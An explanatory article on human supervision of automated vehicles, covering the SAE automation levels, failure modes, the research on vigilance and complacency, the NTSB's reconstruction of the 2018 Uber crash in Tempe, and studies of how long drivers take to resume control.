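# Human supervision of automated vehicles and the risk of cascading failures

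## What do in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean for a vehicle?

Driving automation is hardware and software that performs part or all of the driving for a sustained period. It includes cruise control that keeps a gap to the car ahead, cars that steer and brake on a motorway while the owner watches, and taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People stay involved in nearly all of it, as drivers, supervisors in the driver's seat or remote staff who can help a stranded vehicle. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe a person's involvement as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The position matters for safety because people fail differently in each one. Vehicles also share software, networks and roads, so a failure that starts with one person or car can spread.

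The loop is a control loop in which a driver or automated system senses the vehicle's surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which starts the next round. Human-factors researchers usually describe three nested loops. The innermost maintains speed and lane position over fractions of a second to seconds. The middle loop handles manoeuvres such as overtaking or crossing a junction, over seconds to minutes. The outermost covers choosing a destination and route.

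### One journey in three cars

Suppose a commuter travels by motorway from a suburb to a city office, and halfway there a row of cones closes her lane.

A human in the loop steers, brakes or approves each action, and the vehicle does not proceed without that person. The driver of an ordinary car is in the loop. When she sees traffic cones ahead, she picks a gap in the next lane, turns the wheel and checks that the gap is still open.

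If her car steers and brakes by itself on the motorway but requires her to watch, she is on the loop, meaning that the automation drives while a human watches continuously and may intervene. She still has to notice the cones, but now she also has to notice whether the car is slowing for them and judge how long to wait before concluding that it isn't. She keeps sensing and observing, but acts only when something goes wrong, usually at short notice.

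In a driverless taxi she is a passenger, and humans are out of the loop, which means that no human controls or continuously watches the vehicle while it drives. The taxi's software detects the cones and plans a way past them. If it can't find one, the taxi stops and contacts an employee of the operator, who looks through its cameras and suggests a path. That employee is a human on call, a remote person who acts only in response to a request from the vehicle, a passenger or an emergency service.

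### Where the phrases came from

Engineers have written about people being out of the control loop since at least 1972, when an American patent on automated aircraft control, by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, mentioned leaving the controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s gave the phrase a negative meaning by showing that pilots who had handed over manual control were slower to detect changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand.

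The middle position, on the loop, comes from supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it work and steps in when it goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied supervisory control of undersea robots in a 1978 MIT report. Canellas and Haga (2020) trace the idea of levels of automation to that report in *Unsafe At Any Level*.

The debate on autonomous weapons then made the three terms familiar to a wider public. In that debate, a human in the loop must order each strike, a human on the loop can veto a strike that the weapon has begun on its own, and a weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets with no human order or veto. These meanings fit cars imperfectly, because a strike is a discrete act that somebody can approve or forbid, and driving involves few such acts. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, so a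 supervisor has to anticipate a bad steering movement to veto it.

The Trilateral Human Factors Working Group, a panel of researchers and industry specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, defined the terms more exactly for drivers. Its members found early on that they disagreed about what "the loop" was. They settled on two tests, whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. A driver who has given up physical control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop. This last category is broader than in ordinary usage, because it includes someone who holds the wheel while thinking about something else.

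The group used "monitoring" to mean not only watching the road but also understanding what is happening, including what the automation is doing, and anticipating how it will develop. This need not take conscious effort, since an experienced driver on a familiar road does much of it automatically. The group also treated the three conditions as parts of a continuum rather than separate categories. For instance, a driver is still partly in the steering loop when the car steers itself but pushes back against the driver's hands.

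### The role and the state of attention

The working group's definition describes what a driver is doing at a given moment, whereas the commuter's three cars differ in the job that each design gives her. Writers use "out of the loop" for both, and confusing the two has serious consequences.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 after his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla had sold him a system that he was supposed to supervise, so his role was on the loop. According to Canellas and Haga, Tesla argued that the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention to the road. The better name for such inattention by a supervisor is an out-of-the-loop state, meaning that the supervisor has lost track of the vehicle or the road. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi is just as inattentive, but she cannot be in this state because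 she has nothing to supervise.

The two cases call for different remedies. If supervisors lapse, a manufacturer can track their eyes, warn them, or stop giving people a job they do badly. If the vehicle is designed so that nobody has to watch, driver alertness is irrelevant and the vehicle has to handle problems without human help.

### The SAE levels

Carmakers and regulators mostly classify vehicles using J3016, a numbered scale from the engineering body SAE International. The scale began in 2014 as a common vocabulary for engineers and only later included human roles, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a history of its first ten years. The 2021 revision, published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE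 revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* uses "dynamic driving task" for everything in the two inner loops: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, and responding to them. The task does not include choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over the driving, or brings the vehicle to safety, when the automation cannot continue. Safety here often means a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot finish its trip. The driving that gets it there, such as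 pulling onto the shoulder, is a minimal risk manoeuvre.

With those terms, the levels line up with the three positions roughly as follows.

| SAE level | Who drives (steering and speed) | Who monitors the road | Who is the fallback | Usual human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | In the loop |
| 1 | Human and system share: the system does one of the two | Human | Human | In the loop |
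| 2 | System | Human | Human | On the loop |
| 3 | System, within its design domain | System | Human, after a takeover request or an evident vehicle fault | Out of the loop, but must respond |
| 4 | System, within its design domain | System | System | Out of the loop, often with a human on call |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System | Out of the loop |

The first four columns follow SAE's 2021 text. The last is an interpretation, because SAE does not sort its levels by loop.

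In September 2026 SAE published a new edition with plainer labels. The label for Level 2, previously "partial driving automation", now describes driver support for steering and speed and says that continual supervision is needed. SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) also warns that these labels are not the definitions.

### Where the map breaks down

Level 3 fits these terms worst. While the system drives, the person in the driver's seat may look away, so nobody is on the loop. But that person remains the fallback and must resume driving within a set time after the vehicle issues a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it, and a Level 3 user likewise has to be reachable without having to watch. SAE expects the system to keep driving for "at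 least several seconds" after the request. It also expects the user to react to some faults that produce no request, such as a tyre blow-out that drags the car to one side.

A European glossary entry, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), records the same definition as the current consensus ("DDT" stands for the dynamic driving task). It adds that Levels 4 and 5 assume no such person. Level 3 therefore differs from the levels above it in relying on a human fallback. Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves safely in some circumstances, such as when there is a free shoulder beside them, but they are still Level 3 because they cannot always do so.

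Driverless taxis are also hard to classify. The table gives them no human driver, monitor or fallback, but their operators employ people who respond to calls, and whether the classification is right depends on what those people do. In remote assistance, a distant human gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle controls its own motion. SAE International gives the example of a taxi that has stopped for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2026), has published industry guidance on training such staff. In remote driving, a distant human steers and brakes over a communications link, and SAE does not count this as driving automation. If a supposed Level 4 system occasionally needs a distant person to perform the fallback, SAE classes it as Level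 3, even though a passenger in the back seat could not tell it from Level 4.

The SAE level also doesn't determine whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. A Level 2 parking feature can require its user to stand outside the car and hold down a button on the key fob, and the car stops when the user lets go. That user is in the loop in the strict sense, although the system does all the steering. A test driver who constantly watches a prototype driverless taxi on a public road is on the loop, as at Level 2, but SAE classifies the feature as Level 4 because that is the level its makers intend to put into production.

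### Assigned, not measured

That last rule has drawn the most persistent criticism of the scale. SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer decides what the feature is for and how driving tasks are divided between the feature and the user, and the level records that decision. In SAE's view, no complete set of tests could confirm the level. Poor performance does not by itself change it. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle stays Level 5, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still formally the fallback.

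Canellas and Haga, who previously researched aviation and military automation, think a scale of this kind does harm. They compare Level 2 to a team of two in which only one member has the instructions. The second member knows only that the first may stop working without notice, that the second must then finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely the second's fault. They call the design habit behind this "leftover allocation". Engineers automate whatever they can and assume that the human will do the rest, whether or not the rest makes a coherent job. The driver must also decide when to switch the system off, often without being able to see how its parts depend on each other. Because one car can offer several features at different levels, the driver also has to keep track of which job is currently theirs.

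Other researchers raised similar concerns in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to a summary in the trade publication EE World. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, argued that Level 3 should involve the human more than SAE's version does. John Lee doubted that fine-tuning "who does what" would be enough. Sheridan, whose 1978 work introduced levels of automation, thought that a science of dividing tasks between people and machines might be unachievable, and that design would remain largely a matter of experience and trial and error.

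SAE can fairly reply that it never offered the levels as a design method. Its 2021 text imposes no requirements, does not rank Level 4 as better than Level 3, and forbids fractions such as "Level 2.5". The 2026 edition adds that it "is not a safety standard". A classification needs some basis, and a manufacturer can at least state the intended division of labour before a car is on the road. Canellas and Haga's complaint applies more to those who treat the number as an assurance. Their argument also draws mostly on research in aviation and on the general psychology of monitoring, so it gives strong reason to doubt that drivers can do the Level 2 job but does not establish how often they fail at it.

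The critics are right that a level specifies what a person is supposed to do without showing whether people can do it. Regulators have to assess that separately, as China is starting to do. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reported in August 2026 that a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect in July 2027 and requires the system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and attentive human driver". The manufacturer's intention still determines the level, but the vehicle then has to pass tests. The standard does not cover Level 2, which relies most on a person watching, although the Chinese industry ministry put the share of passenger vehicles with Level 2 assistance at 70.5%.

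### Brittle, cascading and common-cause failures

Levels and loops describe who has which job. A further set of terms describes how the arrangement fails.

A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions, but its performance drops abruptly outside them. For example, a lane-keeping feature might track clean white lines faultlessly for months, then reach roadworks where the old lines show through beside the new ones and follow the wrong pair towards a barrier. In a Level 3 example from SAE International, when the lane lines fade, the system relies on its map and the car ahead for a short stretch, then issues a takeover request if the lines stay hidden. Both systems have limits, but the lane-keeping feature fails at its limit without warning, so nobody has time to prepare. Canellas and Haga apply "brittle" to the driver and the automation together, because a Level 2 design can leave the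 driver with no support at the moment of takeover.

A cascading failure causes further failures in components, vehicles or services that had been working. For example, a weak battery can let a car's voltage drop, which makes the computer that processes the camera images restart. The steering function can then no longer locate the lane, so it disengages. The car drifts into the path of a van, whose driver swerves into the barrier.

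In a common-cause failure, several units fail together because they share a cause, such as one software version or one network. Suppose an operator sends a corrupted map to 300 taxis overnight, and the next morning none of them will move. No taxi's stop led to any other's, so this isn't a cascade, though it looks like one from the pavement. The test for a cascade is whether repairing the first unit that failed would have prevented the other failures. The van driver would not have swerved if the battery had been sound, whereas repairing one taxi's map would have left the other 299 stuck in their depots. The two kinds of failure can also combine. If the taxis had stopped in traffic, they might have blocked an ambulance, and the common-cause failure would then have started a cascade.

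Common causes are also the main threat to backups. A fail-operational vehicle can keep driving safely for a limited time after a fault, instead of only shutting down, usually because it carries spares such as a second computer or a separate power supply. Suppose each of two computers fails on one trip in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something they share, such as a bug in software that both run, both fail about once in a million trips. That is a hundred times as often, although neither computer has become less reliable.

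## Why do people miss failures when they watch a car drive itself?

A driver who supervises a car is one of its backups, and her failures are not independent of the system's. She watches less closely when the car has been driving well, so a long run without mistakes makes her more likely to miss the next one. Researchers described this pattern in factories and cockpits decades before carmakers sold automated steering.

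### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known statement of the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which presents an argument about process plants and aircraft, not an experiment. She describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates everything he can. But the designer also makes mistakes, and he builds them into the machine. He leaves the operator the tasks he can't automate, which is the leftover allocation that Canellas and Haga criticise. In practice, the operator therefore has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

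Bainbridge doubted that anyone could supervise an automated system well. People cannot watch a display closely for long when almost nothing happens on it. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

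Car owners are in a worse position than those operators in some ways. A plant operator is a trained professional who often has minutes to diagnose a fault, while the buyer of a Level 2 car gets a manual instead of professional training and may have two seconds to respond. But the buyer probably still drives by hand on most days, and an obstacle in the lane needs little diagnosis. Bainbridge gave good reasons to expect supervision to get worse as automation improves, but did not measure how much worse.

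### How a supervisor loses track

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, declines with time on the task. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They caught markedly fewer after the first half hour. Supervising an automated car on a motorway is a similar task, and vigilance declines even in careful drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) cites research in which drivers' minds wandered simply because supervising was monotonous. Canellas and Haga add that the workload comes in lulls and spikes, so a driver who has had almost nothing to do suddenly has too much.

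Complacency is a shift of attention away from a system the driver has come to trust. A complacent driver has stopped trying to watch because watching has never proved useful, whereas a driver whose vigilance has declined may still be trying. Complacency is partly reasonable, but drivers see too little of a system to judge how likely rare failures are. A car that fails on average once in 10,000 km has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 km without failing, so most owners of such a car would see no failures early on.

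The effect has experimental support outside cars. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, report a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which people performed worse when automation failed if it had been doing more of the task. This supported the "lumberjack hypothesis", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is about how much the automation does, though, not how reliably it does it. Trust can also fall quickly. A Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) said the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate, after which the driver left the system off for a month.

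Monitoring, in the Trilateral Human Factors Working Group's broad sense, gives a driver situation awareness. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) illustrates this with a sports car whose front wheel is turned. An aware driver sees the wheel, understands that the car might pull out, and expects to brake. A driver who only glances up now and then may see the car but not realize that it is about to pull out.

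Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this loss of situation awareness in a 1995 experiment. Participants did a navigation task with different levels of control over an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves, and slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. The level of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people understand a route better when they work it out themselves than when they watch the answer appear. The experiment timed navigation decisions, not emergency braking, so it supports their explanation but doesn't show how large the effect would be on the road.

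A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. Level 2 in cars is also an intermediate level, but it gives the driver less to do, and on this account people stay aware by doing something. However, De Winter and his co-authors note that some studies found better situation awareness under automated driving when drivers had a reason to stay attentive. They suggest that automation freed visual and mental capacity, which those drivers used to attend to the road.

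Loss of skill, the idea that people who stop steering and braking get worse at both, has the least evidence of all the mechanisms. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence from people who use automation, because a proper test would need one group to use it for a long period while another agreed to go without. They rely instead on older laboratory work, including a 1958 experiment in which participants practised keeping a model plane level and on target, then came back one to two years later. For roughly the first 15 minutes, they performed worse than they had at the end of practice. Other research found that people generally retain such tracking skills well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. Steering is a tracking task, so an owner who rarely steers may do it worse for a while but is unlikely to have forgotten how.

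Mode confusion can affect even alert, skilled drivers. A mode error is an action that would be right if the system were in a different state. SA Technologies, a consulting firm, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A car's lane keeping, emergency braking and traffic-light detection can be separate functions, and drivers have trouble telling which are active. Researchers have watched people in Level 2 cars behave as though the automation was on when it was off. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2023) identifies mode confusion and mistaken ideas of what the system can do as common problems with such cars.

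### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph while one employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

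The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres from the point where it hit her. It could have stopped in well under half that distance. The software instead went through this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
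| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

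The software then waited one second without braking or alerting the operator, who was supposed to be the main safeguard. Uber's engineers had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause began whenever avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than a set limit. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

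Uber had also disabled an independent backup. Volvo had equipped the SUV with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit might have been smaller.

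The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 continuous seconds. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds. She could respond to a failure when the system alerted her in time, but the alert before the fatal crash came far too late to use.

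The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have objected to the phone. People also use phones in ordinary cars, so the crash does not prove that automation caused the distraction, although a driver steering by hand could hardly look down for 26 seconds and stay on the road.

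### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The NTSB's finding holds only if an attentive operator acts on what she sees. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attentive drivers do act. In the study, 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself round a Swedish test track behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a dummy car or a filled rubbish bag.

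Thirty of the drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Their attention dropped sharply within half an hour. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, the longest for 39.6 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had a car that would not brake for the obstacle. They had more thorough instructions, and the car reminded them when they looked away for too long, but 21 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Sixty of the 76 had received training that explicitly covered obstacles the car would not detect, and 16 of those 60 crashed. Half of the 60 also got reminders to hold the wheel, which made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 who got these reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't get them.

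The drivers mostly explained their behavior in terms of trust. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Some were about to steer or brake but waited to see whether the car would. Victor and colleagues concluded that inattention was less of a problem for these drivers than their expectation that the car would act.

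That conclusion fits most of the crashes but not all. The five drivers who hit the bag in the second of the three experiments looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. But looking away evidently still mattered in the third, where 38% of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in those seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided a crash.

The 28% figure is also a poor estimate for public roads. The drivers knew they were in a study, researchers rode in the car, and some drivers guessed that hitting the target would do no harm. The result is stronger evidence that people can watch a hazard without reacting than of how often they do.

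### What driver monitoring changes

Carmakers try to counter inattention with driver monitoring, which uses steering-wheel sensors or a camera aimed at the driver's face to detect a lapse and trigger a warning. On the test track, a researcher simulated this by watching the driver's face on video, and the reminders clearly changed where people looked. Among drivers without reminders, a median of 11.3% of off-road glances lasted more than 2 seconds, compared with 7.0% in the first group to get them, where nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds.

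The effect of reminders on crashes is less clear. The drivers without reminders had a car that braked for them, so the study doesn't show how many people would have crashed with neither reminders nor automatic braking. It might have been many, since only one of those 30 drivers steered before the brakes came on, two seconds from the obstacle. The experiments therefore show that many drivers crashed despite reminders, but not whether reminders prevented other crashes.

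On real roads, drivers learn how the warnings work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. Over the month, they responded to warnings sooner, so fewer warnings escalated, but they kept doing other things between warnings. The sensors also make mistakes. Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it, and one said that the car then switched the automation off. A sensor that measures force on the wheel can fail to detect a relaxed hand, and it cannot detect daydreaming.

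Cameras come closer to measuring attention than checks for hands on the wheel do, and hands-free systems depend on them because they don't check the hands. Federal investigators examined two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es struck stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, a hands-free system with a camera that watches the driver. The crashes show that a car with such a camera can still hit a stopped vehicle, but two crashes can't show whether the camera lowers the crash rate.

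Some researchers want to measure more than gaze. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (2026) uses wearable sensors to classify the driver's state during real Level 2 driving, and notes that differences between people and situations make this difficult. Even a perfect measure of alertness would not have detected the problem on Victor's track, where drivers were alert but expected the car to brake.

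There is good evidence that driver monitoring shortens glances away from the road. This probably prevents some crashes, since a driver can't react to something she hasn't seen, but glance data don't show how many. Estimating that would require comparing crash rates for similar cars with and without monitoring on similar roads.

### When does better automation make things worse?

Even if better automation makes supervisors worse at catching failures, it also gives them fewer failures to catch. The average distance between failures that nobody handles is the average distance between all failures divided by the share the supervisor misses. If that distance grows as automation improves, the drop in failures outweighs the decline in supervision.

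| Distance between failures | Share missed | Distance between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 2% | 5,000 km |
| 500 km | 40% | 1,250 km |
| 10,000 km | 40% | 25,000 km |

When the car improves from one failure every 100 km to one every 500 km, failures become five times rarer. But the driver now misses 40% of them instead of 2%, a 20-fold increase, so unhandled failures become four times as common. If the driver keeps missing 40%, the car has to reach 2,000 km between failures to bring unhandled failures back to their original rate, and 10,000 km to cut them to a fifth of that rate.

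The harm from inattention is also limited, because at worst the driver misses every failure. A car that goes more than 5,000 km between failures does better with a sleeping driver than the original car did with an attentive one.

The claim that better automation makes supervision more dangerous can mean that the supervisor is more likely to miss each failure, which Bainbridge's argument and the research on complacency support. It can also mean that the car and driver together become more dangerous, which is true only while the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the distance between failures. That is most likely partway through a system's development, when it works well enough for people to trust it but still fails fairly often. Lu and colleagues cite researchers who see a similar "uncanny valley" in levels of automation, with the greatest danger at the intermediate levels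 where a human has to monitor.

The sum is somewhat biased in favour of better automation. It treats all failures as equally severe and equally easy to handle, but the failures that remain after years of development may be the strangest ones. It also counts failures per kilometre, and an owner who trusts the system will probably use it for more kilometres. To apply the sum to a real car, researchers would need to measure both the failure rate and the share of failures missed for the same system, and measure them again as the system improved. Victor's 28% is the share missed by one group of drivers after half an hour in one car, so it doesn't show how quickly that share rises as failures become rarer.

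## Can a driver take over in time when the car asks?

The drivers on Victor's test track had to work out for themselves that the car would not brake. A Level 3 car must warn its driver with a takeover request, so the decline in vigilance matters much less. But a driver who has spent ten minutes reading or watching a film may have to start driving within seconds of the request.

### From the signal to steady driving

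Suppose the commuter is reading on her phone when the request sounds. She has to notice it, look up, and work out which lane she is in, what is ahead and who is coming up behind. She also has to choose between braking and steering, put down the phone, get her hands and feet to the controls, and act. Some of these steps overlap. In simulators, distracted drivers usually look up within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within about two. Researchers generally define takeover time as the interval from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking input.

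A driver who has made that first input is not yet driving well. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found in a simulator that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h a car covers more than 1.2 km in that time. Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away. Drifting a little within a lane is not dangerous in itself, so drivers don't need 40 seconds' notice to avoid a crash, but they are poorly prepared to make a sudden lane change just after taking over.

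Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested how drivers respond when the car asks them to take over. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h, told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the automation issued a takeover request. Half the drivers got the request 5 seconds before they would reach the crash (about 170 metres at that speed), and the other half got it 7 seconds before.

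With 5 seconds' warning, drivers who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.1 seconds, so they spent about half of the extra time deciding and kept the rest for the manoeuvre. Both groups still manoeuvred more sharply than people who had been driving by hand and met the same obstacle at the same distance. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² (around 0.7 g) in the 5-second group, compared with 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers, and 5.7 m/s² in the 7-second group, compared with 1.8 m/s². Only a minority of those who changed lanes checked over their shoulder. The lane was empty, but some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if there had been a car in the blind spot.

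The comparison group had only 13 drivers with usable data, and the instructions to trust the car completely make the study close to a worst case. Even so, Gold and colleagues give good reason not to judge a takeover by how quickly the driver reacts, because the drivers with less time reacted faster but generally drove worse.

### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to isolate the effect of each factor.

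| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | 0.29 s slower |
| Sound added to, or replacing, a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
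| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, sound and anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

The first row looks odd because drivers do not always take over as fast as they can. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so a takeover time can be long because the driver is careful or short because the driver is frightened. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise carmakers to give people more time instead of trying to make them faster. They would also ban handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent, since moving the arms from a device to the wheel can take longer than understanding the request.

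In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the automation in a simulator, then take control when prompted, with no emergency. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*, and were longer and more variable for drivers who were reading. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reported, so surprise is unlikely to explain the slow responses. Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the whole range of response times instead of the average.

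The range is correct, but 25.7 seconds should not be taken as the fastest the slowest driver could manage, because that driver had no reason to hurry. The figure is still evidence against using emergency experiments to set how much notice drivers get before a routine motorway exit, since that would rush people who could have had a calm handover.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which may make people slower to react than they would be on a motorway. Other features of the experiments probably make people look faster. Participants have just had instructions, they know that researchers are watching, and most experiments test each person several times, and the second takeover is about a second quicker than the first. The averages also usually leave out people who never responded, because they had no takeover time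 to record.

Crashes are also likely to come from the slowest drivers. An average of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how long a sleeping driver would take, or to the one response in 100,000 that takes half a minute. Response times varied more in conditions with longer averages, but Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish how much time is safe. Each effect probably has the same direction on real roads, though the exact times may differ.

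A 15-minute laboratory session also cannot show how an owner would respond to takeover requests after a year with the car. The owner might improve with practice, or might receive so few requests that each one comes as a surprise.

### When no request comes

In a silent failure, the automation fails to handle a situation and issues no takeover request, usually because it has not detected the problem. The car on Victor's test track failed this way when it kept driving towards the obstacle.

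Zhang and colleagues found that a request to take over made drivers respond 0.58 seconds faster on average. This probably understates the value of a request to a Level 3 user. In the experiments without one, drivers had to react to an event on the road, and a person absorbed in a film could take far longer to notice such an event, or never look up.

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler failure. A simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at about 60 km/h, at first with a margin of more than 7 seconds. Partway through each five-minute drive, the software cut the margin to 3.5 seconds and the car began to tailgate. Participants received a message to brake on two of the four drives and no message on the other two. The 50 participants with valid sessions rated their trust in the system at 4.7 out of 7 after drives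 with a warning and 3.9 after drives without one. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards.

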